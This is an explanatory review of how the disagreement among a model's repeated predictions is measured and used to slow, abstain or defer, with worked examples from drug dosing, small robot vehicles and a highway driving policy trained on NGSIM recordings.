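# Abstaining when a model's repeated predictions disagree, in medical dosing and vehicle control

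## How repeated predictions are used to decide when not to act

Many machine-learning models contain some randomness, so running one several times on the same case gives different predictions. If five predictions of a drug's effect are nearly equal, a doctor has more reason to go ahead than if they are scattered. Engineers and medical researchers have built this idea into vehicle controllers, dosing software and question-answering systems. The amount by which the predictions differ is called their spread. A large spread can count against a risky action, or it can trigger abstention, where the system gives no answer or takes no action. It can also trigger deferral, where the decision passes to a person or another system.

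Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) give a simple medical example in *Second opinion needed*. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to each of 1,000 random variants of a heart disease dataset, which gave 1,000 risk estimates for each of two patients. On the full dataset, the estimated risks were 55% and 65%, close enough that a doctor might treat the two patients alike. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second, and Kompa, Snoek and Beam would flag the second as needing more information before a clinical decision. The larger standard deviation shows that a slightly different set of training patients would have changed the second estimate considerably, but not that the estimate is wrong. The usefulness of the approach depends on whether estimates that vary more are also wrong more often, which has to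 be tested empirically.

### Where the randomness comes from

The most direct way to get several predictions is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same task. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended five neural networks as a default, each starting from different random weights and seeing the training examples in a different order. Kompa and his co-authors followed an older statistical practice, which gives each model its own bootstrapped training set of as many examples as the original, drawn from it at random with replacement. This set contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and bootstrapping made the networks worse in the experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

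Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, used the spread in predictions for a different purpose, to steer a game-playing program towards moves it had not yet learned about. To save computation, they used a single network with a shared body and ten output "heads", each of which could train on its own sample of the data. On Atari games, the amount of data the heads shared made little difference, so they trained every head on all of it. In neural networks, then, much of the disagreement can come from the random starting weights. It reflects gaps in the data only to the extent that different starting weights lead to different predictions where examples are scarce.

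A method that takes less computation uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network to keep it from fitting its examples too closely. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) kept dropout on at prediction time. They ran the same input through one network many times, switching off a new random set of units on each pass, and took the average as the prediction and the variance (plus a constant for noise) as its uncertainty. This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, needs no retraining if the network already uses dropout. Gal and Ghahramani derived it as an approximation to Bayesian inference, but Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors found that interpretation less plausible when the dropout rate has not been tuned to the data. Gal and Ghahramani also gave an example of deferral, in which a machine that sorts letters by postcode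 could hand the uncertain ones to a human.

A third source is a random latent variable, an extra input that represents what the observed inputs do not determine. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, use one in a model that predicts the next moments of highway traffic. The cars' past positions do not determine whether a neighbouring car will brake or change lane, and each new draw of the latent variable produces another possible future. Their model also has dropout masks, so they could hold the latent variable fixed and vary the masks, or the reverse.

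In language models, randomness enters when the output is sampled. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model's weights stay the same from one answer to the next. An operator can change how much the answers vary by adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens.

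### Measures of spread

The usual measure of disagreement among numerical predictions is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, or its square root, the standard deviation, which has the same units as the predictions. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which can be used to compare disagreement across quantities of different sizes. A standard deviation of 10 grams of carbohydrate gives a coefficient of 0.5 for a 20-gram snack and 0.1 for a 100-gram meal. The coefficient is not useful when the mean is near zero.

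Answers that fall into categories have no mean, and there the usual measure is entropy. If a share p of the answers falls into each category, the entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when all the answers agree and largest when they divide evenly. Free text needs one more step, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same content. Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore proposed grouping the answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method further. They sample ten answers to a question and use a second language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. Answers that pass in both directions go into one group. The semantic entropy of question x is then

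SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of the sampled answers in the group, rescaled so that the groups add up to one. Where the token probabilities are hidden, the share of sampled answers in each group can stand in for P(c | x), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performs about as well.

In one example, a model was asked for the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes answered KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D. If seven of ten answers named the first and three the second, the semantic entropy would be 0.61, using natural logarithms. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 when all have the same meaning to 2.30 when all have different meanings. The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it gave the full date in some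 samples and only the year in others. The method put these into separate groups and reported uncertainty, although the answers did not disagree.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, tested an even simpler measure, the number of groups the sampled answers fall into. They also distinguished spread, which describes all the answers sampled for a question, from confidence, which describes one particular answer. If nine of ten samples agree and the system returns the tenth, the spread is low but the returned answer is still an outlier. In their experiments, confidence was the better guide to whether a given answer was right.

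### The penalty rule and the threshold rule

A system can use the spread in two ways. Under the penalty rule it gives each available action the score

mean − λ × standard deviation

and takes the action with the highest score. The penalty weight λ sets how strongly spread counts. Where the predictions are costs, the penalty is added and the lowest total wins. Suppose that five models each predict the benefit of two doses, in arbitrary units:

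| | Predicted benefits | Mean | Standard deviation | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose A | 10, 2, 12, 4, 12 | 8 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Dose B | 6, 7, 6, 5, 6 | 6 | 0.63 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

Dose A is preferred at λ = 0.5 and dose B at λ = 1. The preference switches where λ times the difference in standard deviations equals the difference in means, at λ = 2 / 3.56, or about 0.56. These standard deviations divide the sum of squared distances by five. Dividing by four, the other common convention, moves the switch to about 0.50, so a value of λ tuned in software that uses one convention may not carry over to software that uses the other.

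The rule also has a known defect, which is that it violates monotonicity. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) lists this among the conditions any sensible measure of risk should meet. It requires that an option that never turns out worse than another must not count as riskier. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) notes that penalising an option by a multiple of its standard deviation breaks this condition. Suppose one dose has predicted benefits of 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and another has 6, 6, 6, 6, 16. The second is at least as good on every prediction, but its standard deviation is 4, so at λ = 1 it scores 4 against 6 for the first. This happens because the standard deviation counts unusually good predictions as well as bad ones. Majumdar and Pavone favour measures such as the conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. Averaging the worst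 two of the five predictions gives these two doses the same score, while dose B from the earlier example still beats dose A by 5.5 to 3.

Under the threshold rule, the system acts only if the spread is below a limit, and otherwise abstains or defers. A limit of 3 on the standard deviation would block dose A and allow dose B. The penalty rule only reorders the candidates, so it always selects one, even if the five models disagree widely about all of them. A designer who wants the system to be able to decline has to add a threshold or include "do nothing" as an action with its own score.

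### Lack of knowledge and plain chance

Repeated predictions can differ because of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, which call for different responses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, so more relevant data would reduce it. More data of the same kind would not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the situation itself. Lin and colleagues give an example of ambiguity. The Philadelphia Eagles won the Super Bowl for the 2017 season in February 2018, so a question about the year of the win has two defensible answers.

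The law of total variance separates the two. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply it to neural networks with random weights and a latent variable. In words:

total variance = variance between models of their mean predictions + average variance within a model

If a model gives a yes-or-no event probability p, the outcome has variance p(1 − p) under that model. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) calculates the total variance as the variance of p across models plus the average of p(1 − p). The first term is read as epistemic uncertainty and the second as aleatoric.

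Suppose every model in one ensemble gives a coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads, while in another ensemble, half the models are certain of heads and half are certain of tails. The average prediction is 0.5 in both ensembles, but the models disagree only in the second.

| | Variance between models | Average variance within a model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models predict a fair coin | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
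| Half certain of heads, half of tails | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Suppose half the models in one ensemble are certain of heads and half are certain of tails, while every model in a second ensemble predicts a fair coin. Repeatedly picking a model at random and drawing one outcome from it gives about half heads and half tails for both ensembles, so the outcomes alone can't distinguish them. Separating disagreement between models from randomness within each model's predictions requires sampling several models and several outcomes from each, which is how Depeweg and colleagues estimate the two. In the first ensemble, a single toss shows which half of the models is wrong, so it makes sense to abstain until more information arrives. In the second, waiting for more tosses doesn't help, though the gamble may still be too risky to take.

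Even when epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are separated correctly, a system's designers must still decide how much each should count against an action. Depeweg and his co-authors gave each its own penalty weight and trained controllers on two simulators. On an industrial control benchmark, penalising epistemic uncertainty alone gave the best trade-off between cost and the model's prediction error, and adding an aleatoric penalty made that trade-off worse. On a wind turbine simulator, the best controllers were trained with a heavy aleatoric penalty, which fits the physics, since turbulence strongly affects cost there.

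Researchers also dispute whether the decomposition is sound. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a model that has narrowed a coin's behavior to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between plausible models, close to zero if defined as the number of models still plausible, and dependent on how much training data lay near the case under a third definition. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, across many methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, meaning that they ranked cases almost identically. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) cites critics who want different categories and defenders who blame the current mathematics rather than the distinction. For abstention, it is probably safest to treat "epistemic" as a claim about how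 a given spread was produced, and to check separately whether that spread rises when the model is wrong.

That caution applies especially to language models. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that semantic entropy computed from a single model equals the aleatoric term, the variation within that model. Resampling can therefore miss the model's ignorance when its answers agree.

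### Scoring abstention, and what it costs

Researchers commonly report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. Suppose a model answers five questions, and the uncertainty score is the spread of its repeated predictions. Its three right answers have spreads of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers have spreads of 0.4 and 0.9. The wrong answer has the larger spread in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

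The AUROC judges the ranking as a whole, but a user who abstains needs to know what happens at a particular limit. For that, researchers plot the error rate among the answered cases (the risk) against the share of cases answered (the coverage). Admitting the same five answers in order of increasing spread gives:

| Spread limit | Coverage | Error rate among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% |
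| 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 40% |

A lower curve is better, and the area under it summarizes performance across all the limits in one number. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) plots such a curve for a cervical screening model that keeps its most confident classifications and defers the rest. It measures confidence by the model's highest class probability, so the same test works for signals other than spread.

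A single score can be badly misleading when comparing models that abstain. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it also gives right answers to only 4.95%, against 72%. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about. A fair comparison measures both models at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

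Semantic entropy has done fairly well on both tests with general questions. Farquhar and his co-authors tested open models from 2023, such as LLaMA 2, and measured an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.69 for entropy without grouping by meaning. That still leaves about one pair in five in the wrong order, and they say the method does not suit errors a model makes consistently. Zhang and colleagues compared signals at equal coverage on three open models and three sets of factual questions. Of the answers withheld for high semantic entropy, 85% were wrong, against 59% of those withheld because the model gave them a low probability.

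The right limit depends on how bad a wrong action is compared with abstaining. If a wrong action has a loss of L, abstaining has a loss of a, and a right action has no loss, then acting has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of error is below a / L. Kompa and his co-authors describe this scheme with L set to 1. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose a version for testing language models in which a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. Answering is then worthwhile only when confidence is above t. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. They observe that most benchmarks give zero points for both a mistake and "I don't know", so a guess is never worse than abstaining.

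All these formulas need a probability of error, which the spread of repeated predictions does not provide. To estimate how often a prediction with a standard deviation of 4 units of benefit fails, a developer has to use past cases with known outcomes. The estimate holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, so a limit that looked safe may no longer be safe under distribution shift, when a model is used in situations unlike those it was trained on.

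The loss from abstaining, a, is small when a dose can wait, because a clinician can order another laboratory test or ask a colleague to look again, with some delay and extra work. If abstaining carries a loss of 1 and a harmful dose a loss of 100, the system should act only when the chance of error is under 1%. A moving vehicle has no neutral option, because keeping its speed and braking are both actions. Braking on a busy highway can cause the collision it was meant to prevent, and a human driver may have only seconds to take over. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. For a moving car, a also changes from moment to moment with speed and traffic, so a limit on spread that suits a car moving slowly through a car park can be wrong at 100 kilometres an hour.

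## Small robot vehicles that slow down when collision predictions disagree

A vehicle with uncertain predictions can slow down rather than stop, so that a wrong prediction leads to a gentler collision. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) built a controller on this idea for a small drone and a model car in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*. Both vehicles had to learn from their own collisions, and the controller was meant to keep those collisions slow until the predictions were good enough for higher speeds.

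The work is now dated, since its networks had only two layers of 40 units and took in images of a few hundred pixels, far less than later systems use. But it was an early use of a spread penalty in vehicle control, and it tested whether the spread itself made the vehicle safer or whether any penalty that slowed the vehicle would have worked as well. Several of its successors left out this test.

### The risk-averse collision estimate

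The controller chooses from a fixed list of short manoeuvres: 190 straight flights at various angles and speeds for the drone, and 49 curves for the car. For each manoeuvre, a neural network uses the camera image and the planned commands to predict whether a collision will follow within one to two seconds. The vehicle carries out the first step of the best-scoring manoeuvre, takes a new image and chooses again. After each batch of runs, the networks train again on everything recorded so far, including the collisions.

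The spread comes from several bootstrapped networks, each run repeatedly with dropout left on. A small robot can run only a few networks in real time, too few to estimate the spread well, so dropout adds variety with little extra computation. Kahn and colleagues decided against training a single network to output its own variance. Such a network learns how noisy its training examples are, but nothing in its training makes it output a high variance for an unfamiliar image.

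Each pass through a network produces a number y, and the logistic function L(y) = 1 / (1 + e^−y) turns it into a probability. A y of 0 means a 50% chance of collision. The risk-averse estimate raises y by a multiple of its spread before the conversion:

penalised risk = L(mean of y + λ × standard deviation of y)

With λ = 2, this can reverse the ranking of two paths:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Plain risk | Penalised risk |
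|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path | −2 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Other path | −1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

On average, the networks predict a lower collision risk for the fast path, but their predictions for it vary much more. When λ is above 0.8, the penalty for this variation makes the other path rank as safer. Because y is the logarithm of the odds of a collision, adding the penalty to y multiplies those odds by about 20 for the fast path and 1.6 for the other.

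Kahn and colleagues measure the spread before applying the logistic function because the function is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Suppose y has a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 3. Values within one standard deviation of the mean range from −11 to −5, but the corresponding probabilities range only from 0.00002 to 0.007, so the networks' predictions would all seem to indicate a clear path. Adding two standard deviations to the mean before applying the function gives L(−2), a collision probability of 0.12.

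The full cost of a manoeuvre is a task cost plus the product of the penalised risk, the square of the speed and a fixed weight. The task cost grows as the vehicle departs from its target speed. Suppose the target is 1.2 metres per second, the task cost is the shortfall in metres per second and the weight is 1. If the penalised risk were 0.73 at every speed, the cost would be lowest at about 0.68 metres per second. If the risk were 0.38, the vehicle would keep to the full 1.2. Stopping completely is never the best choice in this example, because at very low speeds the squared term is almost zero while the shortfall still counts in full.

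### Spread against a constant penalty

Kahn and colleagues ran their most informative experiments on a simulated four-rotor drone, which had to fly forward at 0.5 metres per second past a cylinder with a 20-centimetre radius. They used 50 bootstrapped networks, with dropout switching off a fifth of the units. Each experiment had 20 rounds of 20 flights, and they repeated it five times with different random seeds. Without a penalty on spread, the drone came close to its target speed but hit the cylinder at high speed during training. With the penalty, it crashed less often and at lower speeds. Larger values of λ slowed learning, and with the largest value the drone never performed as well as it had without the penalty.

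This result has two possible explanations. The spread may have been largest where the drone was likely to crash. Or the spread may have carried no information, and the drone crashed more gently only because the penalty raised every risk estimate and so led it to fly more slowly. To distinguish between them, Kahn and colleagues replaced λ × standard deviation with a constant that was the same for every manoeuvre and image, and retrained the drone with constants of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100.

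Training with the three smaller constants was no safer than training with no penalty, and the drone kept less closely to its target speed. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone performed much worse. None of the constants balanced safety and speed as well as the spread penalty had.

The two paths in the table show how adding a constant differs from penalising spread. The fast path had a penalty of 3. Adding 3 to both paths gives risks of 0.73 and 0.88, so the fast path still has the lower risk. A constant can change how much risk counts against speed, but not which path has the lower estimated risk. With a constant of 100, both risks are indistinguishable from 1, and the controller treats every manoeuvre as a certain crash. The drone then flies slowly everywhere, even in open space. A penalty on spread is large only where the networks disagree, so the drone can still fly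 fast elsewhere.

Kahn and colleagues also tried raising the weight on collisions while ignoring spread, but this did not reduce crashes either. A likely reason is that the weight multiplies the predicted risk. If the networks wrongly predict a risk of almost zero, even a large weight produces only a small penalty.

These comparisons are good, though indirect, evidence that the benefit came from where the penalty was applied and not from slowness alone. They use crash counts from whole training runs and do not compare the spread before a crash with the spread before a safe flight. The constants were also a factor of ten apart, so one between 10 and 100 might have done better. Kahn and colleagues ran this control only in simulation, with a single obstacle and ten times as many networks as they could run on the real vehicles.

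### The real drone and the model car

The real vehicles used five networks and a dropout rate of 5%. The drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. Its training started with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. The pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the software recorded this as a collision. Over five repeats, the drone had substantially fewer collisions at λ = 2 than at λ = 0, especially at high speed. It also took longer to approach its target speed and was still below it at the end.

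The car was a tenth of full size and had a target speed of 1.2 metres per second. Nobody intervened, so it could hit the obstacle or the walls at full speed. At λ = 1, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than at λ = 0, and drove at comparable speeds. By the end of training, it avoided a collision in almost 70% of runs at both settings. But Kahn and colleagues trained the car only twice at each setting, for about 15 minutes each time, so the 13% difference could easily be due to chance.

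They warn that the method depends strongly on accurate uncertainty estimates. If the spread is too small where the predictions are wrong, the vehicle can crash at full speed. If it is too large everywhere, the vehicle stays slow even after it has learned the task. They suggest the second problem as one explanation for the real drone's shortfall. Another is that the controller did not deliberately try out better strategies and got stuck with a mediocre one.

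### Unfamiliar buildings and pedestrians

Some of the same researchers later tested more directly whether spread gives warning of a crash. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, trained networks on a model car's drives through one building and tested them on 29,138 recorded motions from another, with different floors, walls and corridor widths. The networks predicted the time to a collision. The car would call for a human when the mean prediction, minus a multiple of the standard deviation, fell below two seconds. For comparison, a single network without any spread subtracted a fixed margin instead, which is much like a constant penalty. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted, on the assumption that a human always prevents the crash:

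| Basis of the warning | Car drives itself 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of bootstrapped networks | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Spread from dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 |
| Single network, fixed margin | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Unfamiliarity of the image | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |

The bootstrapped networks beat the fixed margin throughout. Their lead was largest when the car could rarely call for help, though they still missed about a third of the crashes in that case. Dropout did worse than the fixed margin at 50%. The last row comes from a separate model that estimates how much a new image differs from the training images, and it predicted crashes very poorly. A floor of a new colour makes an image unfamiliar without making a crash more likely, so a warning has to depend on disagreement about collisions specifically.

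Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, extended the method of Kahn and colleagues to moving obstacles, using a simulated vehicle that has to avoid a pedestrian. Five networks with 20 dropout passes each give 100 predictions for each of 11 headings. The vehicle chooses the heading with the lowest weighted sum of the mean collision probability, the variance of that probability and the time to the goal. Because slowing down is not always safe, the vehicle steers away from uncertain directions, and the variance is not multiplied by speed. Lütjens and colleagues also calculated the variance after converting the outputs to probabilities, which makes disagreement near 0 and 1 hard to see.

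A vehicle that avoids uncertainty from the start of training may never learn to get around an obstacle. Lütjens and colleagues therefore began training with a negative penalty weight, which rewards disagreement between predictions, and gradually raised it until disagreement was penalized. When an obstacle was close in front of the vehicle, the vehicle collided in 80% of runs with a fixed weight and less often with the rising weight.

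The researchers then degraded the vehicle's observations in four ways that had not occurred in training. The variance, summed over the 11 headings, averaged 0.36 in familiar conditions. It rose to 0.82 with added noise, 1.37 with the pedestrian's velocity hidden, 1.93 with a fifth of the observations missing and 2.41 with the pedestrian's position hidden. The maximum possible is 2.75, which would occur if half the passes predicted a certain collision and half predicted none for every heading. The vehicle had fewer collisions than one without the variance penalty in three of the four conditions. With missing observations, the two collided about equally often, even though the variance was five times its normal level.

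In a fifth test, the vehicle had trained with pedestrians who stepped aside and then met some who did not. Lütjens and colleagues had used this danger to introduce their work, but the variance did not rise significantly. They suggest that the uncooperative pedestrians may have resembled the training data, since cooperative ones also walk in straight lines when they are far away, or that dropout may have been overconfident. The variance rose when sensor data was damaged but not significantly when pedestrians behaved differently, a change that a vehicle among real pedestrians is likely to encounter.

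### Longer flights and larger vehicles

Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach at a much larger scale in ORACLE, a drone planner described in *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction*. They trained its collision network on about 1.5 million simulated examples. For each of 64 manoeuvres, the planner adds a multiple of the predictions' standard deviation to the predicted collision cost. The predictions vary because the planner uses dropout and makes small changes to the drone's estimated velocity, which is often wrong in dark or dusty places.

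In simulation, with familiar obstacles and perfect velocity estimates, neither ORACLE nor a version that ignored uncertainty had any collisions in 20 flights. Nguyen and colleagues then introduced new obstacles and added an error of 1 metre per second to the velocity estimate of a drone flying at about 1.25 metres per second. The simpler version crashed in all 20 flights and ORACLE in 10. Because both conditions changed together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using disagreement between dropout passes. In real-world tests, the drone flew through a cluttered corridor and 110 metres of an underground mine. The follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Visually-Attentive Navigation Using Deep Neural Networks* (2023), replaced dropout with an ensemble and reports corridor flights at 2.5 metres per second and missions in a dense forest.

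Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*, flew the original system 15 times over a 60-metre course among spruces near Helsinki, and it finished only five times. Their improved version finished all 15 flights there and 12 of 15 in a forest with more thin branches. It averages the predictions of three networks, but they also added a separate check that blocks any direction in which the depth camera shows an obstacle too close, because the collision network still occasionally proposed unsafe commands, especially in new or very cluttered places. They also changed several other parts, including the camera processing and the position tracking, so the improvement cannot be credited to the check alone.

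Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, again used a tenth-scale car, this time driving off-road at around 3 metres per second. Several networks each predict a range of outcomes for an action, and the controller judges the action by the conditional value at risk of the combined range, which is the average of its worst outcomes. In one simulated rollover, only one network predicted the danger. The average prediction stayed favourable, but the conditional value at risk fell sharply.

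Stachowicz and Levine also tested a version that still focused on bad outcomes but lacked the measures that capture epistemic uncertainty. Over five simulated training runs, removing these measures raised average failures from 69 to 122 on flat ground and from 100 to 165 on bumpy ground. The full version was faster than the reduced one on flat ground and no slower on bumpy ground. This supports the conclusion from the constant-penalty control that caution helps most when it depends on the model's epistemic uncertainty. On the real car, the full system failed twice in training, neither time above 2 metres per second. A standard method failed four times, including twice above that speed.

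Researchers still combine small ensembles with dropout. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes three networks, with 20 dropout passes each, that predict where a walking robot's feet will land. But Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, drove a full-size off-road vehicle over a 3.5-kilometre course and found that a penalty on the spread of predicted motion was hard to tune. At high speed the vehicle's future position is always uncertain, which is harmless in an open field.

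Gibson and colleagues instead calculate the cost at nine points, the predicted state and eight others spread around it, and use the highest. Uncertainty then slows the vehicle only where one of those points meets a hazard such as a ditch or a tree. Kahn and colleagues had partly avoided the problem by measuring disagreement about collisions instead of position. However, the uncertainty estimate of Gibson and colleagues is mainly aleatoric and comes from a network trained to output its own variance. Kahn and colleagues had rejected this kind of estimate because the variance may not be high on unfamiliar ground.

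## A highway driving policy trained to avoid predictions it is unsure of

A full-size car on a busy highway cannot learn from its own crashes, as the small drone and model car did. Henaff and colleagues therefore trained a driving policy, a network that chooses how a car steers and accelerates, using only recordings of human driving. They first fitted a model of how traffic moves, then trained the policy inside that model. They called the method MPUR, for model-predictive policy with uncertainty regularization.

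A policy trained inside a learned model can come to favour actions whose predicted outcomes are good only because the model is wrong. The recordings contain only what human drivers did, so the model's predictions for a car that swerves across three lanes are close to arbitrary, and some of them will wrongly show a clear road. A robot that made this mistake in the real world would crash, and the crash would become a new training example, but a fixed set of recordings never supplies that correction. Henaff and colleagues therefore penalised the spread of the model's predictions, to keep the policy away from situations the model had not learned.

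### From recordings to a policy

The recordings come from NGSIM I-80, a US government dataset. Cameras on a 30-storey building filmed 45 minutes of traffic on six lanes and an on-ramp of Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The footage gave 5,596 car trajectories, containing about 2 million single-step transitions. Henaff and colleagues used 80% of the trajectories for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They described each moment by the car's position and velocity and a small top-down image of the lane markings and vehicles around it.

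The traffic model takes the last 20 states, an action and a random latent variable, and predicts the state a tenth of a second later. It has a dropout rate of 10% in every layer. Once it has finished training, its weights stay fixed, and the policy trains by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a short stretch of real traffic from the training recordings.
2. Let the policy choose an action, meaning a change of speed and direction.
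3. Draw a latent variable and predict the next state.
4. Calculate the driving cost C of that state, and the uncertainty cost U from repeated predictions with different dropout masks.
5. Give the predicted state back to the policy, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the planned stretch.
6. Add up C + λU over all the steps, and adjust the policy's weights to lower the total.

Every calculation in the loop is differentiable, so the last step can trace how an early action affects cost and uncertainty much later. Predicting longer stretches greatly improved the results.

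The driving cost is a proximity cost plus 0.2 times a lane cost for overlapping the lane markings. The proximity cost covers a zone around the car that lengthens with speed, so the policy can easily lower its cost by driving slowly. Henaff and colleagues blocked the part of the gradient that rewarded this, because otherwise a policy could slow down too much and then speed up only when another car came close.

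For the uncertainty cost, they run the same state, action and latent variable through the model with K different dropout masks:

raw U = Σ variance over the K masks of output j,

where the sum runs over every output j, including each pixel of the predicted image. Predictions further ahead vary more even in ordinary traffic, so they compare each raw value with the training recordings at the same number of steps ahead:

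U = (raw U − training mean) / training standard deviation, or 0 if this is negative.

Suppose raw values five steps ahead have a training mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A raw value of 9 then adds nothing to the cost. A raw value of 16 gives U = 3 and adds 1.5 at the λ of 0.5 that Henaff and colleagues used.

### Which variation the penalty counts

A penalty on all the variation in the predictions would push the policy away from any unpredictable neighbouring car, even in situations that the recordings cover well. Henaff and colleagues therefore use the law of total variance, much as Depeweg and colleagues had done, to split the variance into two parts. The epistemic part is the variance between dropout masks, which stand in for different models, and the other part is the variance across latent draws within each mask. They penalise only the epistemic part.

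Suppose the model predicts the gap to the car ahead, in metres, using two masks and two latent draws:

| | Car ahead brakes | Car ahead keeps its speed | Mean | Variance within the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Mask 2 | 12 | 22 | 17 | 25 |

The means of 15 and 17 have a variance of 1, which is the epistemic part. The aleatoric part is 25, so the total variance is 26. The penalty excludes the 25, however dangerous the braking car may be. The driving cost C accounts for that danger instead, since it rises in predicted futures where the gap closes.

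Averaging over many latent draws for every mask would take a lot of computation, so Henaff and colleagues use a single draw. In the table this makes no difference, because the masks differ by 2 metres in both futures. But if mask 2 predicted 14 and 18 metres, the masks' means would be 15 and 16, with a variance of 0.25, while the single-draw variance would be 4 if the car ahead brakes and 1 if it doesn't. On average, the shortcut can overstate but not understate the epistemic part. The excess also comes from disagreement between masks, so the penalty still measures how much they differ.

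While the traffic model trains, a second network infers the latent variable from what actually happened next, so the variable can carry information about the car's own braking or steering. The model may then learn to predict without using those actions, which makes it useless for teaching a policy. To counter this, Henaff and colleagues replaced the inferred variable with a random one in some of the training steps. A policy trained with randomly drawn latent variables succeeded in 72.1% of test drives, compared with only 30.8% for one trained with variables inferred from the recordings.

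### Results with and without the penalty

In each test drive, the policy controls one car, while all the others repeat their recorded movements without reacting to it. The drive succeeds if the car reaches the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | 100% |
| MPUR, latent variable sometimes replaced in model training | 74.8% |
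| MPUR, ordinary latent variable | 71.8% |
| MPUR, no latent variable | 69.1% |
| Policy trained to match whole recorded trajectories, no latent variable | 63.7% |
| No action (constant speed and direction) | 16.2% |
| Policy trained to imitate single actions | 7.3% |
| No uncertainty penalty, with or without a latent variable | 0% |

The human score is 100% by construction, because a recorded drive fits exactly among the recorded cars. The 0% is more surprising, since the policy without a penalty did worse than a car that did nothing. The costs predicted inside the traffic model explain why:

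| | Predicted driving cost | Uncertainty cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.05 | 1081.2 | 0% |
| With the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 73.5% |

The policy trained without the penalty had less than half the predicted driving cost of the penalised policy. However, it had learned actions whose cost the model wrongly predicted to be low, and on the replayed highway it travelled about 15 metres on average before failing. The penalty raised the predicted cost but kept the policy in situations where the model's predictions were more accurate.

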